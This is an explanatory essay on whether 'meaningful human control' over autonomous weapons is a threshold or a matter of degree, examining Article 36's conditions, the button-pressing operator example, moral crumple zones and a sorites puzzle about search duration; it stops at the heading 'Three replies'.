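# Is meaningful human control over weapons a threshold or a matter of degree?

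## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention in those tasks. The definition depends on what the person and the weapon each do, and has little to do with the weapon's appearance or software. A remotely piloted drone may leave every decision about force to its pilot, as Anews explained in a November 2026 guide to the subject, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. Autonomous weapons are also not all new. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) include air-defence systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. They also include the Harpy NG, a "loitering munition" that can patrol an area for hours in search of targets that fit a description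 and then dives onto one.

People are involved in the use of all these weapons. Someone chose the area, decided what would count as a target and switched the weapon on. Under the provisional definition in the *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, a weapon can count as autonomous even though a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The operator gives up only the choice, and often the knowledge, of exactly which object the weapon will strike, and when and where. Since some human involvement is always present, the dispute is about what kind of involvement is enough, or how much.

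The law that governs such attacks is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, sets out the main duties IHL places on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct force at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions requires feasible steps to limit civilian harm. These duties fall on states and people, since a machine cannot owe a duty. None of them mentions human control, and the lawyer Lena Trabucco has argued for the Modern War Institute that a weapon that passes legal review under the existing rules probably needs nothing more. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament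 research institute, takes a partly opposing view, that rules assigning responsibility for decisions already imply some human judgement.

States discuss the matter mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Each of its protocols covers a type of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. The talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and 128 states were taking part in March 2026, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block what the others want. In November 2026 the parties gave the experts two more years and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

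### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine was less firm. It described the move to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and held that this could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law, compared the two statements. It pointed out that nobody expects a weapon to operate without a human setting some parameters of its mission, so if "human control" means only that, the promise excludes nothing. The paper asked the government to commit to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and named information, a positive human action and accountability among the requirements.

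The phrase "human control" was in use before "meaningful" was added to it, for example in a 2010 statement by experts convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and in a 2012 United States directive. UNIDIR credits Article 36 with adding "meaningful". By April 2016, when Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) appeared, states were coming to agree that the idea should be central to their talks. UNIDIR thought the idea was attractive partly because people without technical training could discuss it, and because they could consider what humans should keep doing without having to forecast what machines would be able to do.

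Vagueness also helped. Richard Moyes of Article 36, who coined the phrase, privately called it a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table, according to his later co-author Heather Roff in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Article 36 conceded that any adjective would be ambiguous. Crootof reports that it preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate", which depends on context, and to "effective" or "sufficient", which concern outcomes. "Sufficient control" would have explicitly named a threshold, whereas "meaningful" can refer either to a test that control passes or fails or to a quality that it has in degrees.

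The drawback is that states can endorse the phrase while meaning different things by it. Crootof imagined one state that requires informed approval of every action the weapon takes, another that accepts an operator who can watch and veto, and a third that considers the original programming sufficient control. Ten years later Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, described a similar range, from a hand on the trigger to an engineer who codes part of the targeting during development, and concluded that the word is too vague to be useful in practice.

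Part of the spread comes from disagreement about what is being controlled and who controls it. Article 36 meant control over individual attacks, but others soon applied the phrase to weapons or to some of their functions. Trabucco imagines a drone that asks for permission to strike a vehicle before it reaches a residential area. With one second left and the operator still deliberating, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. In her view, asking only about the operator overlooks the designers who set the limits of the system's behaviour and the planner who authorised its use in that area.

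### Three components of control

A person may be able to stop a weapon without knowing what it is about to hit, or may know exactly what it will hit but be unable to stop it. Any account of control has to address both situations, which is easier if it treats three components separately.

The causal component is the extent to which the human's actual or possible actions affect whether, when and against what the weapon uses force. If a driving instructor's brake pedal is disconnected, she cannot stop the car with it, however closely she watches the road. The human can also make this difference in advance. Roff observes that no weapon, from the sling onwards, has stayed under physical control after release, and she takes the relevant control to consist of processes and rules. A commander who confines a weapon to one stretch of sea for one hour limits what it can hit, even if she cannot recall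 it.

The epistemic component is how well the human knows the target, the surroundings and the likely behaviour of the weapon. A person can make every decision about a weapon's use and still lack this knowledge. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that operators must know that the system is reliable and that it suits the context. It also argues that control over a projectile depends on the time between decision and outcome, and on what might change in that time. A long flight can therefore weaken two components at once, because the operator's information becomes outdated and she may no longer be able to intervene.

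The normative component is how far the use of force responds to human moral and legal reasons and can be traced to a person who can fairly be held responsible. Suppose a school excludes any pupil who is late three times, whatever the excuse. The head teacher has a causal role because she signs the letter, and she knows the boy was late the third time because he was waiting for an ambulance with his mother. The rule doesn't let her take that into account, so when his parents complain, she can only point to the rule.

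These labels are not standard, but earlier lists make similar divisions. Article 36's action, information and accountability correspond to them roughly. Amoroso and Tamburrini's list fits less closely. They give human control three roles: to act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, to secure the conditions for legal responsibility, and to ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. The fail-safe role has both causal and epistemic components, because it needs a switch that works and someone who notices that things are going wrong. The other two roles are both normative, but one can be fulfilled without the other. For example, an officer might sign a form accepting liability for whatever a weapon does and never think about any particular attack.

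### Degrees, cut-offs and blame

People debating meaningful human control often conflate three questions: whether control comes in degrees, whether "meaningful" marks a cut-off among those degrees, and whether the duty or blame attached to control also comes in degrees.

The least contested of these is that control comes in degrees. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) lists factors by which human control over a technology is "enhanced", including predictability, accurate information for the user and the chance to intervene in time. Each can be present to a greater or lesser extent. Crootof also describes a spectrum, with clear cases at each end and a wide grey area between them.

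Something that varies by degree can still have a line drawn through it. The speed of a car varies continuously, but a driver doing 31 miles an hour where the limit is 30 is speeding. People mature gradually, but in many countries the law begins to treat them as adults on their eighteenth birthday. The Hague Convention (VIII) of 1907 draws a similar line in weapons law by forbidding unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. UNIDIR cites this time limit as a precedent for limiting how long an autonomous weapon may operate.

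So showing that control comes in degrees does not refute a threshold account, on which control either meets the requirement or fails it. Defenders of such an account still need to justify drawing a line, and they could do so in two ways. Legislators might choose a line for convenience, as they do with speed limits, because "stay under 30" is easier to follow and enforce than "drive slowly". A commander just below the line would then have broken a rule without having done anything much worse than a commander just above it. Or the line might exist before any law is written, because below a certain level of control a killing becomes a different kind of wrong. Roff and Moyes report that people have mainly used "meaningful human control" to mean a threshold, but they leave open whether a fundamental one exists, and they expect its position to be settled politically.

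A threshold can also be imprecise. IHL prohibits weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Crootof notes that both standards are clear in extreme cases but leave room for good-faith disagreement in the middle. So the fact that nobody can quantify meaningful control is a weak objection to treating it as a threshold, though it does make such a threshold harder to enforce.

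Whether duty and blame come in degrees is a separate question from whether control does. A speed limit is a sharp line, but blame varies on both sides of it. Many legal systems raise the penalty with the driver's speed, and a driver who keeps to the limit in thick fog may still be at fault. Roff and Moyes want sanctions that match the wrongdoing and the severity of the harm, and UNIDIR refers to "degrees of consequences" for soldiers who break the law. Someone can agree with both and still hold that control is either meaningful or not.

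Blame isn't simply proportional to control, either. A commander who launches a weapon that she cannot recall has less control over any particular death that follows, but may deserve more blame for having launched it. Crootof describes a contrasting case, in which a trained and well-informed operator deploys a thoroughly tested weapon that nevertheless does something that seriously violates IHL. Nobody is criminally liable, because international criminal law requires a wilful act, even though on most accounts the operator had meaningful control.

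### Four positions

The main positions resemble different ways of marking an exam in several subjects. With a single threshold, a candidate either passes or fails, and a bare pass counts as much as a brilliant one. With a pure scale, there is no pass mark. A higher mark is better, but whoever reads it must decide what to make of a middling one. With several floors, the candidate must pass every subject, and full marks in French do not make up for failing mathematics. Under the last position, which combines floors with a scale above them, the candidate must pass every subject, and the total mark then determines the class of the degree.

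Take a commander who has studied a target area for weeks and is about to launch a munition that she cannot call back.

| Position | What it implies for her |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | Her control is meaningful or it is not. If the line is drawn on a total, her knowledge may lift her over it. |
| Pure scale | She has more control than a commander new to the area and less than one who could also abort. Whether she may launch depends on what else is at stake. |
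| Several floors | If the causal floor includes the power to recall, she fails, however well she knows the ground. If choosing the time and place is enough, she may pass. |
| Floors with a scale above | She must clear the same floors. If she does, her knowledge still counts, for instance in how much blame she would bear for a mistake. |

A compensatory rule lets a high score in one component make up for a low score in another. The obvious way to write one is to add up weighted scores, as *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) does with five scores. Whether a rule is compensatory is independent of whether it sets a threshold, since a minimum score can apply to the total or to a single component. Thresholds may also be the same for every weapon or vary with the circumstances. Amoroso and Tamburrini call these uniform and differentiated policies.

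The pure scale has a natural slogan in "the more control, the better", and *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020) rejects it: with systems that learn, human control may be unnecessary for compliance with IHL or even harmful to it. Crootof makes a related point with older technology. A bomber with a pilot on board keeps a human closer to the attack than a precision-guided munition does, but the munition will often kill fewer civilians. A defender of the scale can answer that control is one weight among several and that saving lives may outweigh it. The objection then bites harder on floors, because a floor is exactly what nothing may outweigh, and a high one could rule out the safer weapon. (Crootof's own "floor" is something else. She means that the existing duties of IHL set a minimum which no reading of "meaningful human control" may undercut.)

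### What to ask of each case

Four questions make it possible to compare accounts of control, which range from thought experiments to treaty drafts. One is what the account measures. If one author grades the operator's knowledge and another grades the time the operator has to abort, both may write of "more control" but rank the same two weapons in opposite orders. A second is whether strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. An author who lists several conditions may intend each as a minimum or may care only about the total.

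Human involvement becomes nominal when a human act is formally part of the decision but adds nothing that would make the decision the human's own. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. Few would disagree, but it is harder to say whether such a person has very little control or none, and how much would have to change before her part in the decision counted.

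Finally, the accounts lead to different legal wording. A threshold leads to a prohibition on attacks that fall below it, and floors lead to a list of conditions that an attack must all meet. A scale fits better with a duty like the existing one in IHL to take all *feasible* precautions, which requires more of an army that can do more. Two existing formulas are harder to classify. The United States directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Geneva draft of December 2025 for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Both let the amount vary with the situation, but neither phrase alone settles whether some minimum applies in every situation.

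## The operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on

The usual example of nominal involvement is a person who presses a button every time a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but she doesn't know where the weapon is, what it will hit or why the light has come on. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) give much the same example in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for an American defence think tank. They conclude that a human has fired the weapon, but that human control over it is "far from meaningful".

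Article 36 used an early version of this example in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for delegates to the CCW, to challenge the idea that control is assured as long as a person is "in the loop", meaning somewhere in the steps that lead to an attack. Someone who fires whenever a light comes on is in the loop in this sense. Article 36 (2014) repeated the example six months later and added that states needed to find the "threshold below which" control is no longer meaningful. Roff and Moyes then based the idea of meaningful human control on two premises, that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that pressing a button at a computer's prompting, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense.

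The United States draws a different lesson from the example. Its working paper for the Geneva experts, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), describes an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes a weapon recommends. According to the paper, she might have meaningful control over every aspect of the weapon, but she exercises "little, if any" judgement over the use of force. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that American officials find the word "control" too restrictive because it may suggest that a weapon must depend on constant human input.

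Part of this disagreement is verbal. The American paper uses "control" for roughly the causal component and "judgement" for most of what others mean by "meaningful". The same paragraph argues that automation can improve judgement by freeing the operator from basic tasks, and that taking control away from people sometimes serves their intentions better. Its example is an air force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The choice of word therefore matters, because a government that asks for judgement rather than control can accept a weapon that doesn't need an operator to press a button for each shot.

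### What the example proves

The weapon fires only if the operator presses the button, so her act is causally necessary for every shot. Almost nobody is willing to call this meaningful control, so causal necessity is not sufficient. On Horowitz and Scharre's view, meaningful control doesn't require a separate act for each shot. At least 30 countries have air-defence systems like Phalanx, which fire without anyone pressing a button for each target. People set the rules of engagement, switch the system on, watch it and can switch it off, and Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control.

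They think the problem in the light-bulb case is that the operator acts without information about the context or the consequences. They compare her with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and he may have only seconds to decide. But he combines the sensor data with what he knows about the weapon, the potential targets and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. So the problem in the light-bulb case isn't that the operator presses a button or that a machine prompts her to do it.

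It also matters who switches on the light. If a commander next door does so after studying the target, the attack is under human control, even though the person with the button contributes none of that control. Horowitz and Scharre allow for this division of labour. A pilot who bombs a target that others have chosen may rely on their decisions, provided that this does not amount to "blind trust". The example shows an attack without human control only if a computer operates the light and nobody else has considered the particular attack.

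The example can't show that meaningful control is a threshold, though Article 36 used it to introduce one. The operator is at the bottom of any scale of control, so a threshold account puts her below the line and a scalar account gives her next to no control. Both explain the usual verdict that she lacks meaningful control. Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on world politics, suggested defining meaningful control from such extremes by asking what "meaningless" control would look like. Its two clear cases were launching a weapon without any thought for the targets, the likely consequences or the presence of civilians, and launching one that patrols for ever. The post admitted that this would be "cold comfort" to people who want autonomous weapons banned. To learn more from the example, one has to change the operator's situation a little at a time.

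### Four variants

Suppose she has a clear live picture of the target but cannot refuse. The weapon fires at the end of a countdown, and her button only records that she has seen the picture. If the weapon picks out a school bus, which Article 36 thought possible with existing munitions that detect vehicles by their engine heat, she can see that it is a bus but cannot stop the weapon from firing. Her involvement is nominal because the causal component is missing, as it is for the driving instructor whose brake pedal is disconnected.

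The operator who sees only the light has power but no knowledge, while the one who watches the bus knows what is happening but can't act on it. A compensatory rule that added up the components would give each a middling score, which could be higher than the score of someone with a little knowledge and a little power, who might actually save the bus. That ranking seems wrong, so the two cases count against adding, though not against every kind of scale. Multiplying the components would give both operators zero, because each has a zero in one component. The cases show that nothing can replace a component that is missing altogether, but they don't show that there is a floor somewhere above zero.

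If the operator has the picture and a working veto but only two seconds to use it, her involvement need not be nominal. Horowitz and Scharre mention soldiers who enter a room and have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. Roff and Moyes hold that "timely" action may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context, although at the fast end another system would have to intervene. Whether two seconds is enough depends on how much the operator already knows and what she still has to find out. If she has watched the same stretch of sea all morning, she may see at once that the "missile" on her screen is a helicopter she has been following. But she can't work out in two seconds whether a family is inside a house she has never seen before.

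Her involvement is nominal if she has no time to take in any reason for refusing. The epistemic component explains most of this, but if she has less time than she needs to react, the causal component fails too, because she cannot use her veto. This variant fits a scalar account best, because she can notice more as the time increases from two seconds to two minutes, and no particular second marks the point where her control becomes meaningful.

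In the third variant she has good information, an hour to think and a working veto, but her superiors punish her for using it. All armies punish some disobedience, and an operator who faces a hearing for refusing a lawful strike may still be free to refuse an unlawful one. The problem arises when her superiors punish every refusal, whatever the reason. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* contrasts a morally responsible agent, who controls her own reasoning, with one whom others have coerced or manipulated. On that view, the punishment weakens the normative component because the strike now depends on her fear as well as on the facts about the target.

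How much the threat of punishment weakens her control depends on how severe the punishment is. Most people would blame her for approving the strike on the bus if refusing risked only a poor performance report, but few would if it risked execution. Even then, "nominal" seems the wrong word for her control, because duress excuses people for things they have done, and she did approve the strike. The practical result may still be the same for the commander who relies on her, because he can't count the veto as a safeguard if no operator ever dares to refuse.

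In the last variant, she has all the information and time she needs and may refuse without penalty. She is an expert, she checks every recommendation, and she always agrees because the machine is always right. After a thousand strikes, her record is identical to that of someone who pressed the button whenever a light came on, but her involvement isn't nominal, because she would have refused to strike the bus.

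### Three tests of nominal involvement

Three obvious tests could justify these verdicts. On the difference test, involvement is nominal if the human's act makes no difference to the outcome. On the reason test, it is nominal if the human could not have recognised a reason to refuse. On the blame test, it is nominal if nobody could fairly blame the human for the strike if it were wrong.

The difference test needs a comparison. If it compares pressing the button with not pressing it, the operator's press determines whether the weapon fires, so the test wrongly counts her as having control. The test works better if it compares her with a wire running from the light to the weapon, because the wire would have fired the same shots.

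| Operator | Difference test (against a wire) | Reason test | Blame test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the light is on | Nominal | Nominal | Nominal for this strike, though she may deserve blame for taking the job |
| Sees the target but cannot refuse | Nominal | Not nominal | Nominal |
| Has two seconds | Depends on what she can notice and act on | Depends on what she can notice | Depends on what she can notice and act on |
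| Faces punishment for refusing | Nominal if she always gives in | Not nominal | Depends on the punishment |
| Always agrees with a machine that is always right | Nominal | Not nominal | Not nominal |

The expert is the hard case for the difference test. A wire would have fired the same thousand shots she did, so the test doesn't distinguish her from the operator with the light. A defender of the test could widen the comparison to include recommendations the machine could have made but didn't. The expert then passes, because the wire would have fired at the bus and she would not have. But the result now depends on what she would have noticed and done, which is nearly the same criterion as the reason test.

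The reason test gives the wrong result for the operator who watches the countdown, because she recognises the reason but can do nothing about it. The test must also require that the human could have *acted* on the reason. With that addition, it matches the verdict on every variant. The revised test resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's reasons-responsiveness theory, which applies a similar idea to whole systems. It also allows a gradual transition from nominal to weak involvement. For example, an operator whose screen shows only whether there is a red cross on the roof can refuse only for that reason.

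The blame test measures something other than control. A woman who agrees to fire an unknown weapon at unknown targets may deserve blame for agreeing, even though she controls almost nothing that follows. The test may also be circular. Horowitz and Scharre hold people responsible because they make informed, conscious decisions, so anyone deciding whether to blame an operator must first ask what she knew and could do.

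The expert raises a further problem if the machine is incapable of error, rather than merely always right. A case like the bus then cannot arise, so what she would have done about it seems irrelevant. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which is the level of trust people can have in its performance. With a perfect machine, indirect control would prevent every error and the expert would never need to override it. Whether she should stay depends on why a human was wanted there. She is redundant as a fail-safe, but she still fulfils the aim of having a moral agent take the decisions that affect people's lives.

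Real machines make errors, so it matters in practice whether the expert is still checking. *Normative Epistemology* borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's condition that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. An expert who has stopped looking would approve the bus as readily as the tank, so she does not know that the tank is a tank, even though she is right. No one can tell this from her record of approvals, and she may not have noticed it herself, because people easily come to rely on machines that are usually right. Her commander could find out by slipping false recommendations into her queue with the weapon disconnected.

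### The moral crumple zone

An operator without power may be worse than no operator. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone, as summarised by the ethnography organisation EPIC, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, whether or not anyone intended it to. Memex's *This morning’s Observer column* mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber car.

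None of these involved a weapon, but weapons can raise the same problem. In 2003, early in the Iraq war, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite this as a real example of a malfunction for which there may be no human responsible. In its paper, the United States draws another lesson from Patriot accidents, that failures often result from operator error and that better training could prevent them. Both may be partly true. The crew is the easiest part of such a system to blame, and neither paper gives enough detail to show how much of the blame the crews deserved.

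If a weapon has no operator, investigators of a wrongful strike have to start with the people who designed, approved or deployed the weapon. If an operator pressed a button, investigators can name her before they get to those people. Her presence may also make others less careful. Engineers, for instance, might accept more errors because "a human approves every strike".

One reply is that even a weak check may stop some errors. If five of every hundred recommended strikes are mistaken and a hurried operator catches one of them, the people who would have died in that strike have good reason to want her there, however unfair her position. Military practice offers some support. Article 36 reports that the British Brimstone missile could select its own targets, but that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a human to monitor each attack until impact. That was a better check than a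 hurried glance, but it suggests that a human who can intervene only late is still worth having.

This reply doesn't work for the operator with the light, because she can't recognise an error. She could refuse at random, but that would stop lawful and unlawful strikes alike. Even when an operator can catch some errors, the case for a weak check depends on how other people respond to it. If the engineers let mistakes rise from five in a hundred to seven because the operator is there, and the operator catches one, six remain, one more than without the check.

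One can accept both the worry and the reply by keeping the check without leaving the blame with the person who performs it. Roff and Moyes suggest a similar approach. They give primary accountability to those whose actions most directly tie the system together, but they also want it to extend to the organisations that produce such systems, with standards that divide responsibility equitably.

Article 36 asked that control be "meaningful not formulaic". A treaty that required only that a human approve every strike would be formulaic, because the operator with the light does that. To exclude her, the treaty would have to require that operators have information about the target. To exclude the other nominal cases, it would also have to ensure that operators have the power and time to stop a strike, and protect those who refuse for good reason. Even then, it would demand much less than most people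 mean by meaningful control, since an operator who could check the target's roof for a red cross, and nothing else, would satisfy it.

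## Article 36's list of necessary conditions

In its April 2013 policy paper, Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control over an individual attack. First, the operator and others who plan the attack need adequate information on the target area, why any specific object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. Second, a human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

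Information belongs to the epistemic component of control, action to the causal component and accountability to the normative one, but the action and accountability requirements cover only part of their components. An operator who starts an attack by a positive action may have no means of stopping it. Accountability comes after the event, and the list does not mention whether the operator was free to refuse beforehand. According to a footnote in the same paper, choosing to comply with the law has value only if the people involved could have chosen otherwise. Article 36 did not make this a requirement, so an operator whose superiors punish every refusal could still meet all three requirements.

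Accountability is also a strange condition to include in a test of control. Suppose two crews carry out the same attack with the same weapon, information and care, but one serves a government that has just passed an amnesty for its soldiers. On Article 36's list, only the crew without the amnesty has meaningful control. Roff and Moyes partly answer this by holding that accountability also works in advance, because people who expect to face consequences adjust their behaviour. If so, an amnesty would tend to make crews careless, but accountability would then be a cause of good control rather than a part of it.

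The words "individual attacks" add a further requirement. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need specific and timely consideration. A commander therefore can't satisfy the list once, at launch, for everything the weapon does afterwards.

### Two later versions

Roff and Moyes's 2016 version has four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. The first element is new, since the 2013 list put no condition on the machine, and so is the possibility of intervening after the start. Roff and Moyes want designers to build weapons that degrade gracefully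 when they malfunction and that let a user find out why the system acted as it did. On their account, control begins with design and training before hostilities and continues with accountability afterwards. But a general who controls only the overall strategy does not satisfy the requirement, because human judgement has to apply at the tactical level, where the attacks take place.

Article 36 (2016), a background paper for the same meeting in Geneva, weakens one demand. Moyes now asks for knowledge of "target profiles", the types of object that a weapon will identify as targets, instead of information on why a specific object has come up as a target. The change matters for sensor-fused weapons, which detect vehicles by their engine heat. A commander fires one over an area she has chosen, and it homes in on the first match. She may fail a strict reading of the 2013 wording because she has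 no information about the particular vehicle it will strike, but she can pass the 2016 wording if she knows the profile and the area well enough.

Horowitz and Scharre started instead from current practice, looking at how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews use weapons today and asking what the cases have in common. Their first component is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. The second is that operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The third is that engineers design and test the weapon, and armies train its operators, so that the operators have effective control over its use.

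This version adds training and drops the power to intervene after launch. Horowitz and Scharre count some "fire and forget" missiles as under effective control because trained operators understand how the missiles will behave. Accountability is no longer a separate condition, since they expect it to follow when people make informed decisions. This avoids the problem of the two crews. Horowitz and Scharre also leave open whether control has to cover each attack.

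Horowitz and Scharre base these choices on the rule that a definition is impractical if it excludes weapons that armies now use without controversy. This rule is sensible if the aim is to get states to adopt a definition, but it cannot show that control over existing weapons is good enough, because a lack of controversy may only mean that few people have looked closely.

### Failing one condition

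Horowitz and Scharre describe Article 36's conditions as "necessary requirements". If each of them is necessary, an attack that fails one fails the test, however well it does on the others. Article 36 added that the requirements were "not necessarily limited to" the three it named, so they are not jointly sufficient. Writing M for meaningful control and I, A and R for information, action and accountability, the list asserts

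M → (I ∧ A ∧ R)

and leaves the converse open. It can show that an attack lacks meaningful control. It cannot show that an attack has it, because the attack might fail some condition that nobody has written down.

Requiring a minimum level of every component has an awkward consequence. If each component were scored from 0 to 10 with a minimum of 5, a commander with 5, 5 and 5 might have meaningful control, but one with 9, 9 and 4 could not, despite the higher total. A defender of the list has to accept such results or set the minimums so low that they exclude only cases like the operator who fires whenever a light comes on.

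The 2016 papers are a little more flexible. According to Article 36's background paper, all the areas "cumulatively contribute" to the extent of human control, but an attack must pass tests of "sufficiency" in each area before the overall extent can be called sufficient. This sets a floor in each area rather than a single threshold on the total. The floors are not entirely independent. The same paper suggests that a weapon may need some capacity for timely intervention if it operates over a longer period, because the commander's information goes out of date. A weapon with a short flight may therefore be acceptable without a way to stop it. But nothing in the paper suggests that excellent information could make up for a lack of accountability.

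If every condition is necessary, a single one that nobody can meet is enough to rule a weapon out. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that does not represent the organisation's formal policy, calls the listed elements useful but doubts that people can fulfil them once artificial intelligence selects the targets. To keep control of the morally relevant decisions, the human would need to understand the data, where they came from and the logic of the algorithms. She would also need time, which conflicts with the main attraction of these weapons, their speed.

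The post gives Phalanx as an early example of a weapon without meaningful human control, because an operator can do little once it is active. Horowitz and Scharre count the same system as under meaningful control. They disagree with the post over whether decisions made before the shooting starts can replace decisions made during it. If they can't, the threshold account leads to a ban on many existing weapons as well as future ones.

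Article 36 wanted the list to lead to a prohibition. Its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) called for a treaty that would create a positive obligation of meaningful human control over individual attacks and, "by doing so", prohibit systems that operate without it. Two years later, the organisation proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons systems as weapons with elements of autonomy that operate without "the necessary forms of human control". Under that definition, states would have to agree on which forms of human control are necessary, but not on a list of forbidden technologies.

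### Adequate, timely, reliable

"Positive action" seems to be a yes-or-no condition, but most of the other key words in the three versions express degree: information has to be "adequate", "accurate" or "sufficient", intervention "timely", technology "reliable", and accountability "to a certain standard". A weapon that strikes the wrong object once in a million firings is reliable by most standards, and one that does so every second time is not. Nobody has fixed a figure in between, so although the test has only two verdicts, there is no exact boundary between them.

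In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published "minimum necessary standards" that required a commander to have "full" awareness of the target area, sufficient time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. "Full" is less vague than Article 36's "adequate" because it names the top of the scale. Horowitz and Scharre preferred "adequate", objecting that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. They considered information adequate if it allows a person to make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful. This definition helps to identify the relevant facts, such as whether there is a school beside the target, but it doesn't specify how sure the commander must be that the school is empty.

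The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* is more critical and argues that the phrase has yet to establish a clear and enforceable standard. But many legal standards are vague, as the earlier examples from IHL show, and the more serious worry is that there is no boundary for a standard to clarify.

### From a rifle to a swarm

Greek philosophers had a puzzle called the sorites, from the Greek word for heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Anyone who accepts both statements has to accept, after enough repetitions, that a single grain is a heap.

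A version for weapons begins with a soldier who fires a rifle at an enemy she can see. Horowitz and Scharre regard killing with a sword or bare hands as the ideal form of human control, and the rifle is not far from it. A guided missile comes next. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes cruise missiles that fly great distances but strike targets that a human chain of command has identified, selected and approved. Next is a loitering munition such as the Harpy, which searches for enemy radar. Saxon observes that the last human decision is the launch, not a judgement about a target. (The manufacturer told him that a human always takes part in acquiring targets, though the company's publicity said the Harpy detects and attacks radars autonomously.) The series ends with a swarm that roams a region for weeks and attacks whatever fits its target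 description.

These four stages are far apart, and a critic could point to the gap between the cruise missile and the loitering munition, where people stop choosing the particular target. Saxon thinks that the line between "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" weapons is becoming difficult to discern. But the puzzle doesn't have to cross that gap. It can use the loitering munition alone and vary only how long it searches:

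1. A commander has meaningful control over a munition that searches for one minute.
2. If she has meaningful control over a munition that searches for a given number of minutes, she also has it over one that searches for one minute more.
3. Therefore she has meaningful control over a munition that searches for three weeks.

Three weeks contain 30,240 minutes, so the second premise has to hold 30,239 times. Each time it seems hard to deny. For example, a commander who has control over a search of 359 minutes would not seem to lose it if the search lasted 360.

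Article 36 gives a similar example in which the area varies. It might be reasonable for a weapon to strike the individual vehicles of a fighting group within an area the commander knows. As the group spreads out, she understands less about where the weapon will strike. Article 36 asks at what point her understanding becomes so diluted that a legal assessment is unreasonable, and concedes that the law alone does not settle this. It also holds that a larger area or a longer time always reduces control when the surroundings are equally complex. So neither side denies that the extra minute makes a difference. The second premise is only that one minute is too little to make meaningful control stop being meaningful.

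The puzzle also arises in politics. In 2013 Article 36 warned of a "slippery slope" towards weapons with more autonomy and less human control unless states defined meaningful control. A government that wants a new weapon can always argue that the weapon hardly differs from one already in service. Horowitz and Scharre's ground rule makes this argument easier, because once a weapon enters service without protest, a definition must not exclude it.

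Saxon calls swarms a "tipping point" because larger and faster ones will make it impossible, or nearly so, to keep human reasoning as part of the system. This gives a reason for drawing a line at swarms. But swarms also become larger and faster by small steps, so the puzzle could start again with a swarm of two.

### Three replies

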